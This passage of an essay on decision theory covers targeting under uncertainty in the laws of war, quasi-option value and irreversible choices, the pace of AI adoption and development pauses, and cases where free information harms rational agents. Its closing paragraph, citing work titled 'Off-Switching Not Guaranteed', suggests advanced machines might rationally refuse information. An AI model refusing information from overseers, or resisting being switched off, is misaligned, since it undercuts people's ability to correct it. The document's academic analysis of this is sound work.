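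The ceiling also causes problems. Once a rescue is worth 99, saving another thousand people can add no more than 1. The problem with the skiers also returns. Suppose saving ten people is worth 65 and saving twenty is worth 88. Each shot has an expected disvalue of 0.04 × 1000 = 40. Shooting one skier has a net value of 65 − 40 = 25, so each shot seems right by itself, but shooting both has a net value of only 88 − 80 = 8. Whether you should fire the second shot depends on whether you assess it alone or as part of a sequence. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the approach needs a principled way to choose between these assessments.

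Some deontologists object to putting a number on the risk, because recklessness then matters only because of the harm it might cause. Suppose one officer looks at the drone pictures and another doesn't bother, and both hit a real command post. Both score 60 because the results are the same. Many people would say the second officer still did something wrong, because he was willing to kill whoever was inside without checking who they were.

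### What the laws of war require

Another solution is to apply the limit only after a reasonable inquiry. The officer could not then rely on his 4% estimate until he had looked at the pictures. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in wars between states, takes roughly this approach.

The Protocol forbids making civilians the object of an attack, whatever the military advantage. But if an attack on a military target would kill civilians as a side effect, commanders have to weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage, and must not attack if the deaths would be excessive.

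Philosophers have long used a similar distinction, the doctrine of double effect, to defend absolute prohibitions. They hope that people can be certain of their intentions even if they can't be certain of the results. Huemer points out that this doesn't remove the problem, because a pilot may know exactly which people he intends to kill without knowing whether they are innocent.

Under Article 57 of the Protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective and not civilians or civilian property. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An officer couldn't protect himself by ignoring the drone pictures, because that would violate the duty to verify even if the building turned out to be a command post.

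The International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol discusses how much checking is feasible. It accepts that commanders often have to rely on others for information about a distant target, but says that if they have even a slight doubt, they must ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. Some of the governments that negotiated the treaty took "feasible" to mean whatever was practically possible in the circumstances, including circumstances relevant to the success of military operations. The commentary says that including military success makes the definition too broad, because commanders might use it as an excuse to neglect civilians. It leaves the interpretation of "feasible" to common sense and good faith.

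Doubt may remain after all feasible checks. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the article gives no percentage. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it would apply this presumption only to "substantial doubt" that remained after a commander had assessed the information reasonably available. The declaration gives no figure either, but a 31% chance that the people in the building are civilians would presumably be substantial doubt.

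The word "feasible" also brings back the weighing that absolutists wanted to avoid. One officer might only need to look at drone pictures, but another might have to send a patrol across a minefield to check. He has to decide how many of his soldiers' lives to risk to find out whether he is about to kill civilians, and the absolute ban on attacking civilians doesn't settle that.

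## Waiting before an irreversible step

An artillery officer who holds his fire today can attack tomorrow, but he can't bring back anyone he kills by mistake. Similarly, a landowner can clear an old forest whenever she likes but can't put it back, and a software agent can delete a file later but may be unable to recover it once deleted. If an act is irreversible and better information is on the way, there seems to be a good reason to wait. In the 1970s economists worked out how much weight this reason deserves. It usually deserves some, but ordinary reasons for going ahead can outweigh it.

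### The forest

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that when the environmental damage from an activity is uncertain, the efficient policy will restrict the activity in some important cases. Henry (1974) developed a similar idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Neither argument assumes that people dislike risk. Both correct a mistake in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares carrying out a project now with never carrying it out, and so leaves out the option of deciding later.

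Suppose developing a forest now yields 20 this period and 40 the next. Preserving it yields nothing this period. Next period the preserved forest will be worth 100 if one of its plants turns out to contain a valuable medicine and 0 if none does, and the landowner thinks these are equally likely. If she preserves the forest now, she can still develop it next period and get 40. Her prospects are as follows:

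- If she develops now, she gets 20 + 40 = 60.
- If she waits but learns nothing, she will have to choose next period between 40 from developing and an average of 50 from preserving. She will preserve, so waiting is worth 50.
- If she waits and learns what the forest is worth, she will keep it if it is worth 100 and develop it if it is worth 0. Waiting is then worth (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 40) = 70.

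The quasi-option value is the value of what she will learn, given that she puts off the irreversible step. Waiting is worth 70 if she learns and 50 if she doesn't, so the quasi-option value is 70 − 50 = 20. The net gain from waiting is only 10, because her best alternative is to develop now, which is worth 60.

A landowner who forgot that she might learn more by waiting would compare the 60 she would get by developing now with the 50 she would expect from waiting, and clear the forest. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the quasi-option value as a tax that would correct her mistake. A tax of 20 reduces the value of developing now to 40, which is less than 50, so she waits.

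If this period's yield from development is 35 instead, developing now gives 75, while waiting and learning still gives 70, so the landowner should develop. The quasi-option value is still 20, because the extra yield changes neither of the two figures for waiting. Good's theorem doesn't apply to waiting here, because it covers only free information. If she could find out today what the forest was worth, her expected payoff would be (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 75) = 87.5, so the information would be worth 12.5. To get it by waiting, she has to give up this period's 35, which is a loss only if the forest turns out to be worthless. The expected loss is therefore 17.5, more than the information is worth.

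Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note partly to clear up a confusion between these two quantities. The quasi-option value is never negative, but the net benefit of preservation can be. They also warn against treating the quasi-option value as one more benefit of the forest, alongside its timber or its beauty. An analyst who has already worked out that waiting and learning is worth 70 would count the quasi-option value twice if she added another 20 for it. In the second case, her total would be 90, and she would wrongly preserve the forest.

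The information the landowner gains by waiting also has to be reliable. Suppose that waiting gives her time for a botanical survey that is right with probability *q*, whatever the truth is. If she preserves the forest after a favorable survey and develops it after an unfavorable one, she can expect (0.5 × 100*q*) + (0.5 × 40) = 50*q* + 20. In the original example, that exceeds 60 only if the survey is right more than 80% of the time.

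### Two kinds of option value

Economists who study investment have a related concept called option value. A company that builds a factory can rarely get its money back, so it too may do better to wait for news about prices. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out this theory in a 1994 book, and some economists took their option value to be the same as quasi-option value. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) shows how the two differ.

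The quasi-option value takes it for granted that the landowner waits, and measures how much better off she is if she learns something. The Dixit–Pindyck option value measures how much she gains from being able to wait at all:

Quasi-option value = value of waiting and learning − value of waiting without learning

Dixit–Pindyck option value = better of (develop now, wait and learn) − better of (develop now, never develop)

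Traeger adds a "simple option value", the benefit of being able to develop later even if no news comes. It is zero in both examples so far, because a landowner who waited and learned nothing would keep the forest anyway. It matters in a third case, where the first-period yield is 20 again but the chance of a valuable plant falls to 35%.

| | Original example | Yield of 35 this period | 35% chance of a valuable plant |
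|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Never develop | 50 | 50 | 35 |
| Wait, learn nothing | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Wait and learn | 70 | 70 | 61 |
| Quasi-option value | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Simple option value | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Best choice | wait | develop now | wait |

Traeger gives a decision rule for each concept. With the quasi-option value, the landowner should develop now only if the project's net present value (the first row of the table minus the second) exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. In the third case the net present value is 25, which is more than the quasi-option value of 21 but less than 21 + 5 = 26, so she should wait. The rule for the Dixit–Pindyck value is easier to use. If it is positive she should wait, and if it is zero she can compare developing now with never developing. But she can't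 see from a Dixit–Pindyck value of 0 that learning would have been worth 20 if she had waited, so Traeger recommends the quasi-option value to anyone who wants to see the trade-off.

Even official guidance uses the terms inconsistently. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the increase in expected value from waiting. Under that definition, the value in the original example is 10 rather than 20. A reader who finds a positive quasi-option value in a report therefore needs to check which definition it uses before concluding that delay is best.

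There is little evidence about how large these values are in practice. In a study described in the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified preserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but the effect was much smaller than that of other questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. They estimated that the compensation people wanted for giving up another year of learning was more than 75% of their average willingness to pay for the cleanup, though the sample was only 158 people.

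### When delay is irreversible too

Waiting often does more permanent damage than in the forest example, where it can lose at most one period's crops. Some people argue that governments should put off controlling greenhouse gases until climate science improves, because they can't recover money spent on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. The OECD chapter points out that warming continues in the meantime and may also be irreversible. A principle of avoiding irreversible steps can't settle this question, because both options include one.

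The same is true of approving a new medicine. Suppose a regulator thinks a drug has a 95% chance of saving 100 lives a month and a 5% chance of saving nobody and eventually killing 3,000 of the people who take it in the first month. Another month of study would reveal which. If she approves the drug now, it will cause an expected 150 deaths (0.05 × 3,000). If she waits, an expected 95 people whom the drug would have saved will die (0.95 × 100), so she should wait. With a 3% chance of disaster, the figures would be 90 and 97, and she should approve the drug at once.

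The deaths on both sides are equally permanent but not equally visible. If the drug proves deadly, everyone will know who approved it, while hardly anyone can name the patients who died during the extra month of study. A regulator who worries about blame may therefore wait too long, even if her calculations are correct.

### Facts that only acting reveals

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the forest would arrive whether or not anyone developed it. The economist A. Myrick Freeman objected in 1984 that people can sometimes learn the effects of development only by developing. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development, but not necessarily for a large amount of it.

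Suppose nobody can find out what the forest contains without clearing part of it, and that clearing a tenth is enough. The cleared tenth yields 6 over the two periods, and the rest is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, for a total of 69. Clearing a tenth is then better than developing everything (60) or waiting without learning anything (50). Now suppose instead that the chance of learning what the forest contains equals the share the landowner clears. If she clears a share *f*, she can expect 60*f* + (1 − *f*)(50 + 20*f*), which is highest when she clears three quarters. Even then she can expect only 61.25, barely more than the 60 from developing everything.

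Fisher and Hanemann doubt that cases like this are typical in conservation. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of plants without cutting down the forest. It therefore matters whether people are uncertain about the profits from development, which development itself often reveals, or about the value of what would be destroyed, which research can often reveal.

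### When the choice is a matter of degree

If a choice is all or nothing, the prospect of learning always favors keeping the option open. Epstein (1980) gives a short proof of this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Someone who has taken a completely irreversible step can't use later information, so the prospect of better information raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of acting unchanged.

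Many choices are matters of degree, however, such as how much of a forest to clear or how much money to save. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) notes that some conclusions about option value need to be modified for such choices. Epstein had already found that the effect of expecting to learn more can go in either direction. In one of his models, a planner decides how much farmland to pave over for highways, and should pave less if she expects to learn more. But this doesn't hold for everyone who divides a resource over time.

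Epstein's main counterexample concerns saving. A woman has 100 to spend over three periods that matter equally to her. Money she saves in the first period keeps its value, while money saved in the second will either double or halve, with equal chance. Saving more at first is the flexible choice, because she can spend the money later but can't recover money she has already spent. Even so, she won't necessarily save more if she is going to learn about the return before the second period.

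Whether she should depends on how much she minds uneven spending. With a standard utility function for someone who minds it a good deal (a relative risk aversion of 2), she should save 67.9 in the first period if she won't learn the return in time, and 67.6 if she will. With a relative risk aversion of ½, the prospect of learning raises her savings from 68.0 to 68.6. Learning will help her make better use of whatever she saves, which is a reason to save more. But it also makes her future more comfortable, so she can afford to spend more now.

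In another of Epstein's examples, a firm must order machinery before it learns what its product will sell for, but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning may lead the firm to order more machinery or less, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that ordering more can be the more flexible choice. If workers can't easily do the machines' job, a firm with more machines can vary its output over a wider range. On their definition of flexibility, the firm moves towards the more flexible choice whether it orders more machinery or less.

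Narain and colleagues accept that the savings example is a real exception, but think it is a special case with probably little practical importance. A strong preference for steady consumption is not strange, though, so the exception may matter more than they suggest. The effect in the numerical example is less than half a percent of the woman's savings. The example shows that caution doesn't follow from irreversibility and learning alone, but it doesn't show that people should generally be bolder when they expect to learn.

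### How fast to adopt AI

Economists have applied these ideas to artificial intelligence and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people will learn what harm it does.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy whose industries can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some industries will be unable to switch back. The longer no disaster occurs, the more confident people become that none will. In one example, the chance of a disaster is 20% at first, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

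Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. In the same example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and half of the industries that have switched can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower for the faster-improving technology because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. The result reverses if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces.

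During this wait, people learn whether a disaster is coming, but they forgo extra output. The loss is small at first because the example starts with two equally good technologies. After ten years, a technology that improves by 0.6 percentage points more per year is only about 6% better. If AI is already much better than the alternative at some tasks, waiting sacrifices more output from the first day, and the 40-year figure is too high for those tasks. Acemoglu and Lensman advise readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

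They also explain why companies would adopt the technology faster than is good for everyone else. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that damages democracy, since it bears only part of the harm. They suggest taxing the use of the technology or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

In their model, people find out about a disaster at the same rate no matter how few industries have adopted the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use AI. Laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how millions of people change their behavior, as it may with a social media algorithm that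 seems harmless in a short trial. AI that writes essays may demotivate students at first but offer them new ways to learn over time, and a brief test might pick up only the first effect.

Suppose, for example, that full use of AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 50% chance that it also does damage of 25 in each period. Its expected value in the first period is 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, so a regulator who couldn't learn anything would forbid it. But if one period of full use would reveal whether AI does this damage, and she could then withdraw it, she should allow it. Half the time she will withdraw it, and the other half she will get another 10, so the second period has an expected value of 5 and the total is 2.5.

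If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning by doing leads regulators with different estimates of harm to choose more similar levels of adoption. Suppose that when AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI. Without the prospect of learning, a regulator who thought the chance of harm was 38% would allow full adoption, and one who thought it was 42% would allow none. Gans's model implies that if they expect to learn by doing, the first should start with adoption of about 54% and the second with about 46%.

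Gans therefore treats early adoption partly as an experiment. It shows which harms occur in practice, but people suffer those harms until regulators can respond, and regulators may be unable to reverse some of them. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. This seems a better lesson from his model than rapid adoption everywhere, but it helps only with harms that show up on a small scale. A trial in ten schools could reveal that students had stopped reading, but not what happens to the job market when every graduate has used AI.

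### A pause with something to find out

These models are about how fast people should use AI. A separate debate is about how fast companies should develop more capable systems. In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the best time to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. He mainly considers the interests of people already alive, and compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

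By a rough calculation, delay might be hard to justify if only people alive now count. About 60 million people die each year, or around 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence would save all of them if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who also counted future generations would accept a much longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. Bostrom often favors moving quickly until such a system is within reach, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. During the pause, researchers could study the system itself instead of guessing what it would be like.

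In 2023 an open letter, which Gans quotes, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. An obvious objection is that a pause without a plan to learn has no information value. The OECD chapter makes the general point that people gain nothing by delay if they can't resolve their ignorance. The letter did propose using the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would oversee. But writing rules is different from discovering a fact, and the value of the pause would depend on whether anyone learned something that changed what the companies did next.

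In the original forest example, waiting is worth 70 if the landowner learns what the forest is worth and 50 if she doesn't. If the research has probability *r* of being carried out, waiting is worth 50 + 20*r*, which is more than the 60 from developing now only if *r* is above one half. A landowner who waits without commissioning a survey therefore loses 10 compared with developing now, even though clearing the forest is irreversible. Gans likewise says that governments that choose delay also need policies to make sure that the learning takes place.

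A pause can have benefits besides information. Governments might use the time to strengthen computer security or retrain workers, which would reduce the damage AI could do even if nobody learned anything new about it. But supporters who make this argument have to show that these preparations would happen during a pause and wouldn't happen without one.

Suppose an AI company waits 90 days before it lets a much stronger model help build the next one. In that time, the company could learn whether the new model is safe enough to do that work. Each wait would delay later models and their benefits by about three months, and the company might fall behind competitors that didn't wait.

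Watching the model for 90 days would reveal very little about slow-moving dangers. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, where a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive, 90 days without one lower its probability only from 20% to 19.8%. A wait this short therefore has to rely on tests for specific faults that testers can finish in the time. The company would also need to know beforehand which results would stop it from using the model.

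## Whether free information can harm a rational agent

Some philosophers think a person can have good reason to refuse information even without the ordinary drawbacks of delay, fees or dangerous tests. Good's theorem rules this out only under certain assumptions, and critics have found cases where those assumptions fail and a person expects to do worse if she looks before choosing. It is often unclear whether such a case shows that refusing is sensible or that the theory of choice she follows is flawed.

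### Disliking risk

Good assumed that people maximize expected utility, but many people's choices don't fit that assumption. Suppose you hold one of 100 lottery tickets, numbered 1 to 100, but don't know which one. You can choose which list of prizes applies to it.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| List 2 | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
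| List 3 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| List 4 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

The economist Maurice Allais devised the problem in 1953, and this version comes from *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019). Many people prefer List 1 to List 2 because List 1 is safe, but prefer List 4 to List 3 because neither is safe. No assignment of utilities can justify both preferences. Tickets 12–100 should not affect either choice, because they pay the same on Lists 1 and 2, and the same on Lists 3 and 4. For the other tickets, the two choices are identical.

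The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that allows both preferences. You start with the worst payoff and add each possible improvement multiplied by a number smaller than *p*, such as *p*², where *p* is the probability of getting at least that much. List 2 pays at least $1,000 with probability 0.99 and a further $1,000 with probability 0.10, so it is worth (0.99² × 1000) + (0.10² × 1000) = 990.1. List 1 is worth 1,000, so you choose it.

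Suppose you can find out for free whether your ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, List 2 is worth (10/11)² × 2000, or about 1,653, and you will choose it. If it isn't, both lists pay $1,000. Looking first therefore has the same results as choosing List 2, which is worth 990.1. You should refuse to look, and would pay up to $9.90 to avoid it.

Jill could be in the same position if she were offered a free test that is inconclusive nine times out of ten and otherwise points to the right drug 99.2% of the time. By expected utility, the test is worth about 1.1. If Jill squares probabilities as above, she will follow a conclusive result, because the drug it points to is worth 82.5 and drug A is worth 80. But before she sees the result, taking the test is worth only 78.5, so she should prescribe A without testing.

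*Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak, 2010) argues that it is not rational to gather evidence when the risk of being misled outweighs the likely gains. If you hold ticket 1 and correctly learn that it is among the first 11, you will be tempted to choose List 2, which will leave you with nothing. Expected-utility maximizers run this risk too, but for them the likely gains always make up for it.

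Defenders of expected utility object that a bookie could exploit you by charging to keep the news from you. Ahmed and Salow collect several answers. Such bookies don't exist, and you could avoid them if they did. You can't complain that you paid for something you could have had for free, because you knew you would switch to List 2 if you looked. Expected utility theory also has awkward results of its own. If money is worth less to you the more you have, and you would always turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, the theory implies that you should turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

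A more conciliatory response is that refusing evidence can make sense financially but is still bad for the accuracy of your beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that Buchak's theory doesn't allow this compromise, because if you are as wary of risk in pursuing accurate beliefs as in pursuing money, avoiding evidence can sometimes be the right way to pursue accuracy.

### Credences without exact numbers

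Good also assumed that a person has an exact credence in everything that matters to her decision. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, consider someone who doesn't. In their example, two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how many of each color are in each urn. A fair coin will pick an urn, and someone will draw a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

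The chance of black is exactly 50%, so the bet is worth 1. If you first learn that the coin picked urn X, the chance of black depends on how many black marbles are in X, which could be any number from zero to ten. Your credence in black spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Learning which urn was picked has made you less certain what the bet is worth.

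Some philosophers recommend judging each option by its lowest possible expected value. If you follow this rule, you will take the bet now but decline it once you know the urn. Looking is therefore worth 0 and not looking is worth 1, so you would pay almost 1 to avoid learning a fact that you could have ignored.

Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better on every probability you take seriously. Once you know the urn, you may either bet or decline. They prove that this rule always permits you to look. It sometimes also permits you to refuse, or even to pay to avoid looking. They accept this result because they think inexact credences are reasonable and no plausible rule for acting on them does better.

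They compare a person with inexact credences to a committee. Suppose one member is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and another is sure that they are all in Y. If either could decide alone, she would want to know which urn it was, because she would then bet only if it was the one she thought was full of black marbles, for an average of 1.5. But neither controls how the committee will vote after it learns which urn it is, so neither can be sure that looking will help.

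But this permission is very broad. In this example, the rule allows you to pay 1.4 to avoid learning the urn and then take a bet worth 1, even though you could have looked, declined the bet and lost nothing. The rule doesn't require you to pay, but that won't do much to satisfy someone who thinks rational people never pay to avoid free evidence.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

Jill should ignore the 95% accurate test and prescribe A, but suppose there is a 10% chance that she will be so impressed by the result that she prescribes the drug it indicates. That drug has an expected utility of 45, compared with 80 for A. Seeing the result would therefore lower her expected utility by 3.5, so she should ask the laboratory not to tell her.

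Good's proof assumes that a person is certain she will conditionalize. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that she shouldn't be certain of this. Psychologists have found that people often misjudge evidence, and even someone who has always conditionalized perfectly could have good reason to doubt that she will do so next time.

An agent who doubts that she will respond rationally to useful information can be better off without it. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can watch one toss of a coin before betting on the next. She doesn't know which way the coin is biased, if at all, so heads on the first toss should raise her credence in heads on the second to 2/3. A bet on heads that wins or loses 1 would then be worth 1/3. But she might overreact and take a bet on heads that wins 2 or loses 10, which is worth −2. If the probability that she will overreact is ε, watching is worth (1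 − ε)/3 − 2ε. This is negative when ε is more than 1/7, and she should then choose not to watch.

Neth proves that if a person has any doubt about whether she will conditionalize, there is some decision for which she should refuse free information. The proof assumes that her errors would be unrelated to which act is best. But a slight doubt may matter little in practice. If Ann thinks there is a 5% chance that she will overreact, she should still watch the coin.

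Many familiar precautions make sense for this reason. A teacher who knows that George got an A last time may give that too much weight when grading his next paper, so she grades without seeing names. An investor who checks her shares every day may sell because of a meaningless dip. A patient may see a worrying trend in two normal blood tests and demand treatment he doesn't need.

Neth concludes that defenders of expected utility can no longer criticize rival theories for letting people refuse information, since expected utility theory does so too. But Ann refuses because she is afraid of updating in a way she now rejects, while a follower of Buchak's theory may refuse even when she is certain that she will conditionalize perfectly.

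### When a choice is evidence

Good's proof also assumes that a person's choice is not evidence about how things already stand, an assumption that fails in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A psychologist has already predicted your choice, and she put in the million only if she expected you to take the opaque box alone. Suppose her predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make.

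Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act. Taking only the opaque box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, so you should take one. Skyrms asks what you should do if the experimenter offers you a peek inside the opaque box and predicts just as accurately for people who get this offer. After looking, you would take both boxes, since that gets you an extra $1,000 whatever you saw. Peeking would therefore be a sign that the box was empty, and you would pay up to $799,000 to avoid it.

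Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz discussed this kind of failure in 1980, and Patrick Maher did so in 1990. One response is to adopt causal decision theory, under which agents judge an act only by what it would cause. In Newcomb's problem, these agents take both boxes whether or not they look inside first, so looking does not make them worse off.

However, free information can harm agents who follow some causal decision theories. Pettigrew describes a proof by Michael Nielsen (2024) that identifies the theories that avoid this. Those theories work out what would happen if you performed an act by moving the probability of each possible world to worlds where you perform it. The proportion that goes to each of these worlds must not depend on your credences.

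The apparent absurdity of refusing the peek adds little to the older argument about how many boxes to take. Someone who thinks it is right to take one box should want to avoid seeing anything that would make her take two. She can also point out that people like her usually leave with a million dollars.

### Evidence that overlaps

Good assumed that exactly one of several non-overlapping results will come up. Pettigrew describes a man whose pocket holds a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If you ask, he will say "rose or teal" when it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. His answer will be true, but the two possible answers overlap. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't.

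If you don't ask, you will decline the bet, because its expected value is (3 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1/3. If you ask and simply accept what he says, your credence in teal will rise to 1/2 whichever answer he gives. The bet will then seem worth 1/2, and you will take it. So if you ask, you are sure to accept a bet that you now expect to lose money on. Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow call an inquiry "biased" if you know beforehand that it will make you more confident of something no matter what you find.

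The obvious reply is to consider why the man chose those words. He says "teal or ochre" only if the handkerchief is ochre, so you should decline the bet after that answer and accept it after the other. Asking is then worth 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Miriam Schoenfield proved in 2017 that in cases like this the best plan is to conditionalize on having received the evidence, not just on its content.

But this plan works only if you can tell what evidence you received. Ahmed and Salow adapt an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson to argue that you sometimes can't. A clock has no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. From a quick look, you can judge the direction only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, but you can't tell that this is exactly what you have learned, because then you could work out that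 the hand was at 53.

Suppose you can bet that the number the hand points to is odd, or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, you would take neither. If you look and the hand is at 53, you can only narrow the number down to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you will be 67% confident of "even" and buy that bet, which loses because 53 is odd. You will buy the losing bet wherever the hand points, so looking is certain to cost you 60 cents.

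Ahmed and Salow give another version in which you can't protect yourself by noticing which bet attracts you and buying the other. If the number is odd, you get a slightly longer look without realizing it, and so identify the number exactly. You now favor "odd" every time. You win 40 cents half the time and lose 60 cents the other half, an average loss of 10 cents.

Some philosophers think you can always tell what your evidence is. Others think you would be most confident of the middle position, and the problem disappears if you are at least 50% confident of it. Ahmed and Salow reply that your eyesight might be too poor for that. If you had guessed the position many times and been right only a third of the time, you would have no reason to favor the middle. Even if their example doesn't describe real eyesight, it shows that the theorem depends on how perception works.

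Overlapping evidence isn't always harmful. The economist John Geanakoplos proved in 1989 that the theorem still holds if the evidence meets three conditions. It must be true, two possible bodies of evidence may overlap only if one leaves open every possibility that the other does, and evidence that rules something out must also show you that it does. The clock fails the last two. Kevin Dorst and colleagues later identified exactly how far an expected-utility maximizer has to trust her future credences for the theorem to hold. For instance, if she learned only that she would later expect at least 5 mm of rain, she should now expect at least 5 mm, and the same should hold for every other quantity.

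Ahmed and Salow recommend replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. This may not require learning the answer yourself. For example, if a machine could read the clock exactly, you could tell it to bet on "odd" when the number was odd and on "even" when it was even, and you would win 40 cents every time. Following this advice can't make your prospects worse, because you can still tell the machine to do the same thing whatever the answer is.

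### When other people react

A woman wants to sell a car that is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound one is worth $8,000 to her and $10,000 to a buyer. If neither of them knows which it is, its expected value is $4,000 to her and $5,000 to the buyer, so they can agree on a price of $4,500.

A mechanic now offers to inspect the car for free, but she will have no way to prove what he tells her. If the buyer knows about the inspection, he will assume the car is worthless if she offers it for less than $8,000. He won't pay $8,000 or more for a car that has an even chance of being worthless, so they can't agree on a price. Her expected payoff falls from $4,500 to $4,000. If she could have the car inspected secretly, she would keep it if it was sound and sell it for $4,500 if it was worthless, for an average of $6,250. The information is valuable to her, and the harm comes from the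 buyer knowing she has it.

Information can also destroy a chance to insure. Suppose two farmers each have a crop worth 100. They know that a flood will ruin one of the crops, but not which. Both would rather have 50 for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing, so they agree to share whatever survives. If they saw a perfect forecast before agreeing, the farmer whose crop was safe would refuse to share. The forecast would therefore make both farmers worse off in expectation. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect in 1971.

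Neither case contradicts Good's theorem, which assumes that getting the information doesn't change a person's options. Bradley and Steele treat spoilers similarly. If someone tells you who committed the murder in a detective novel, you pay nothing, but reading the book becomes a different and duller experience. These examples show that information can have no price and still not be free in Good's sense.

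### Whose fault the refusal is

Most of these refusals would be unnecessary if people could decide beforehand what to do after each result and be certain to stick to it. You could look at the lottery ticket and take List 1 regardless. You could learn which urn it was and bet anyway, or peek into the opaque box and still take only that box. Jill could read the 95% test and prescribe A. In these cases, the information is harmful only because it will lead to a choice that the person now opposes. The car and the crops are different because a private resolution would not bring back the buyer or the other farmer.

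It is rational to refuse free information when it would lead you to make a mistake, as when Jill overreacts, and this isn't a flaw in any theory of choice. The same is true of the clock case if Ahmed and Salow are right about perception, because the person's evidence is unclear and she can't correct for that. But when you refuse to learn about your lottery ticket, you expect neither a mistake nor unclear evidence. On Buchak's theory, you should choose List 1 now, but List 2 if you learn that your ticket is among the first 11, even though you had already taken that possibility into account. This counts against her theory, and the same problem counts against judging bets by their lowest expected value.

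The objection isn't decisive. Settling the matter would require an argument for ignoring outcomes that two options share, such as the prizes for tickets 12–100, that doesn't already assume free evidence is always welcome. Ahmed and Salow point out that Good's theorem can't provide one, because its proof relies on expected utility theory. Alternatively, if it could be rational to carry out an earlier plan that no longer looked best, people who follow Buchak's theory could accept free information without expecting it to harm them. Until one of these arguments succeeds, it is reasonable to count the refusal against the theory and weigh it against the objection to calling the common preferences about the four lists irrational.

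Free information is most likely to harm ordinary people through their own reasoning or other people's reactions. Few will ever bet on an unmarked clock or meet a psychologist who can predict their choices 90% of the time. Machines may have more trouble with free information than people expect. According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), exact conditionalization is at least as hard as finding the shortest route through many cities, which no known method does quickly in every case. Real systems will have to approximate, and a sufficiently advanced one would realize that it might get the answer wrong. Designers may also want machines to be wary of risk or to use inexact probabilities, which could give them other reasons to refuse information.

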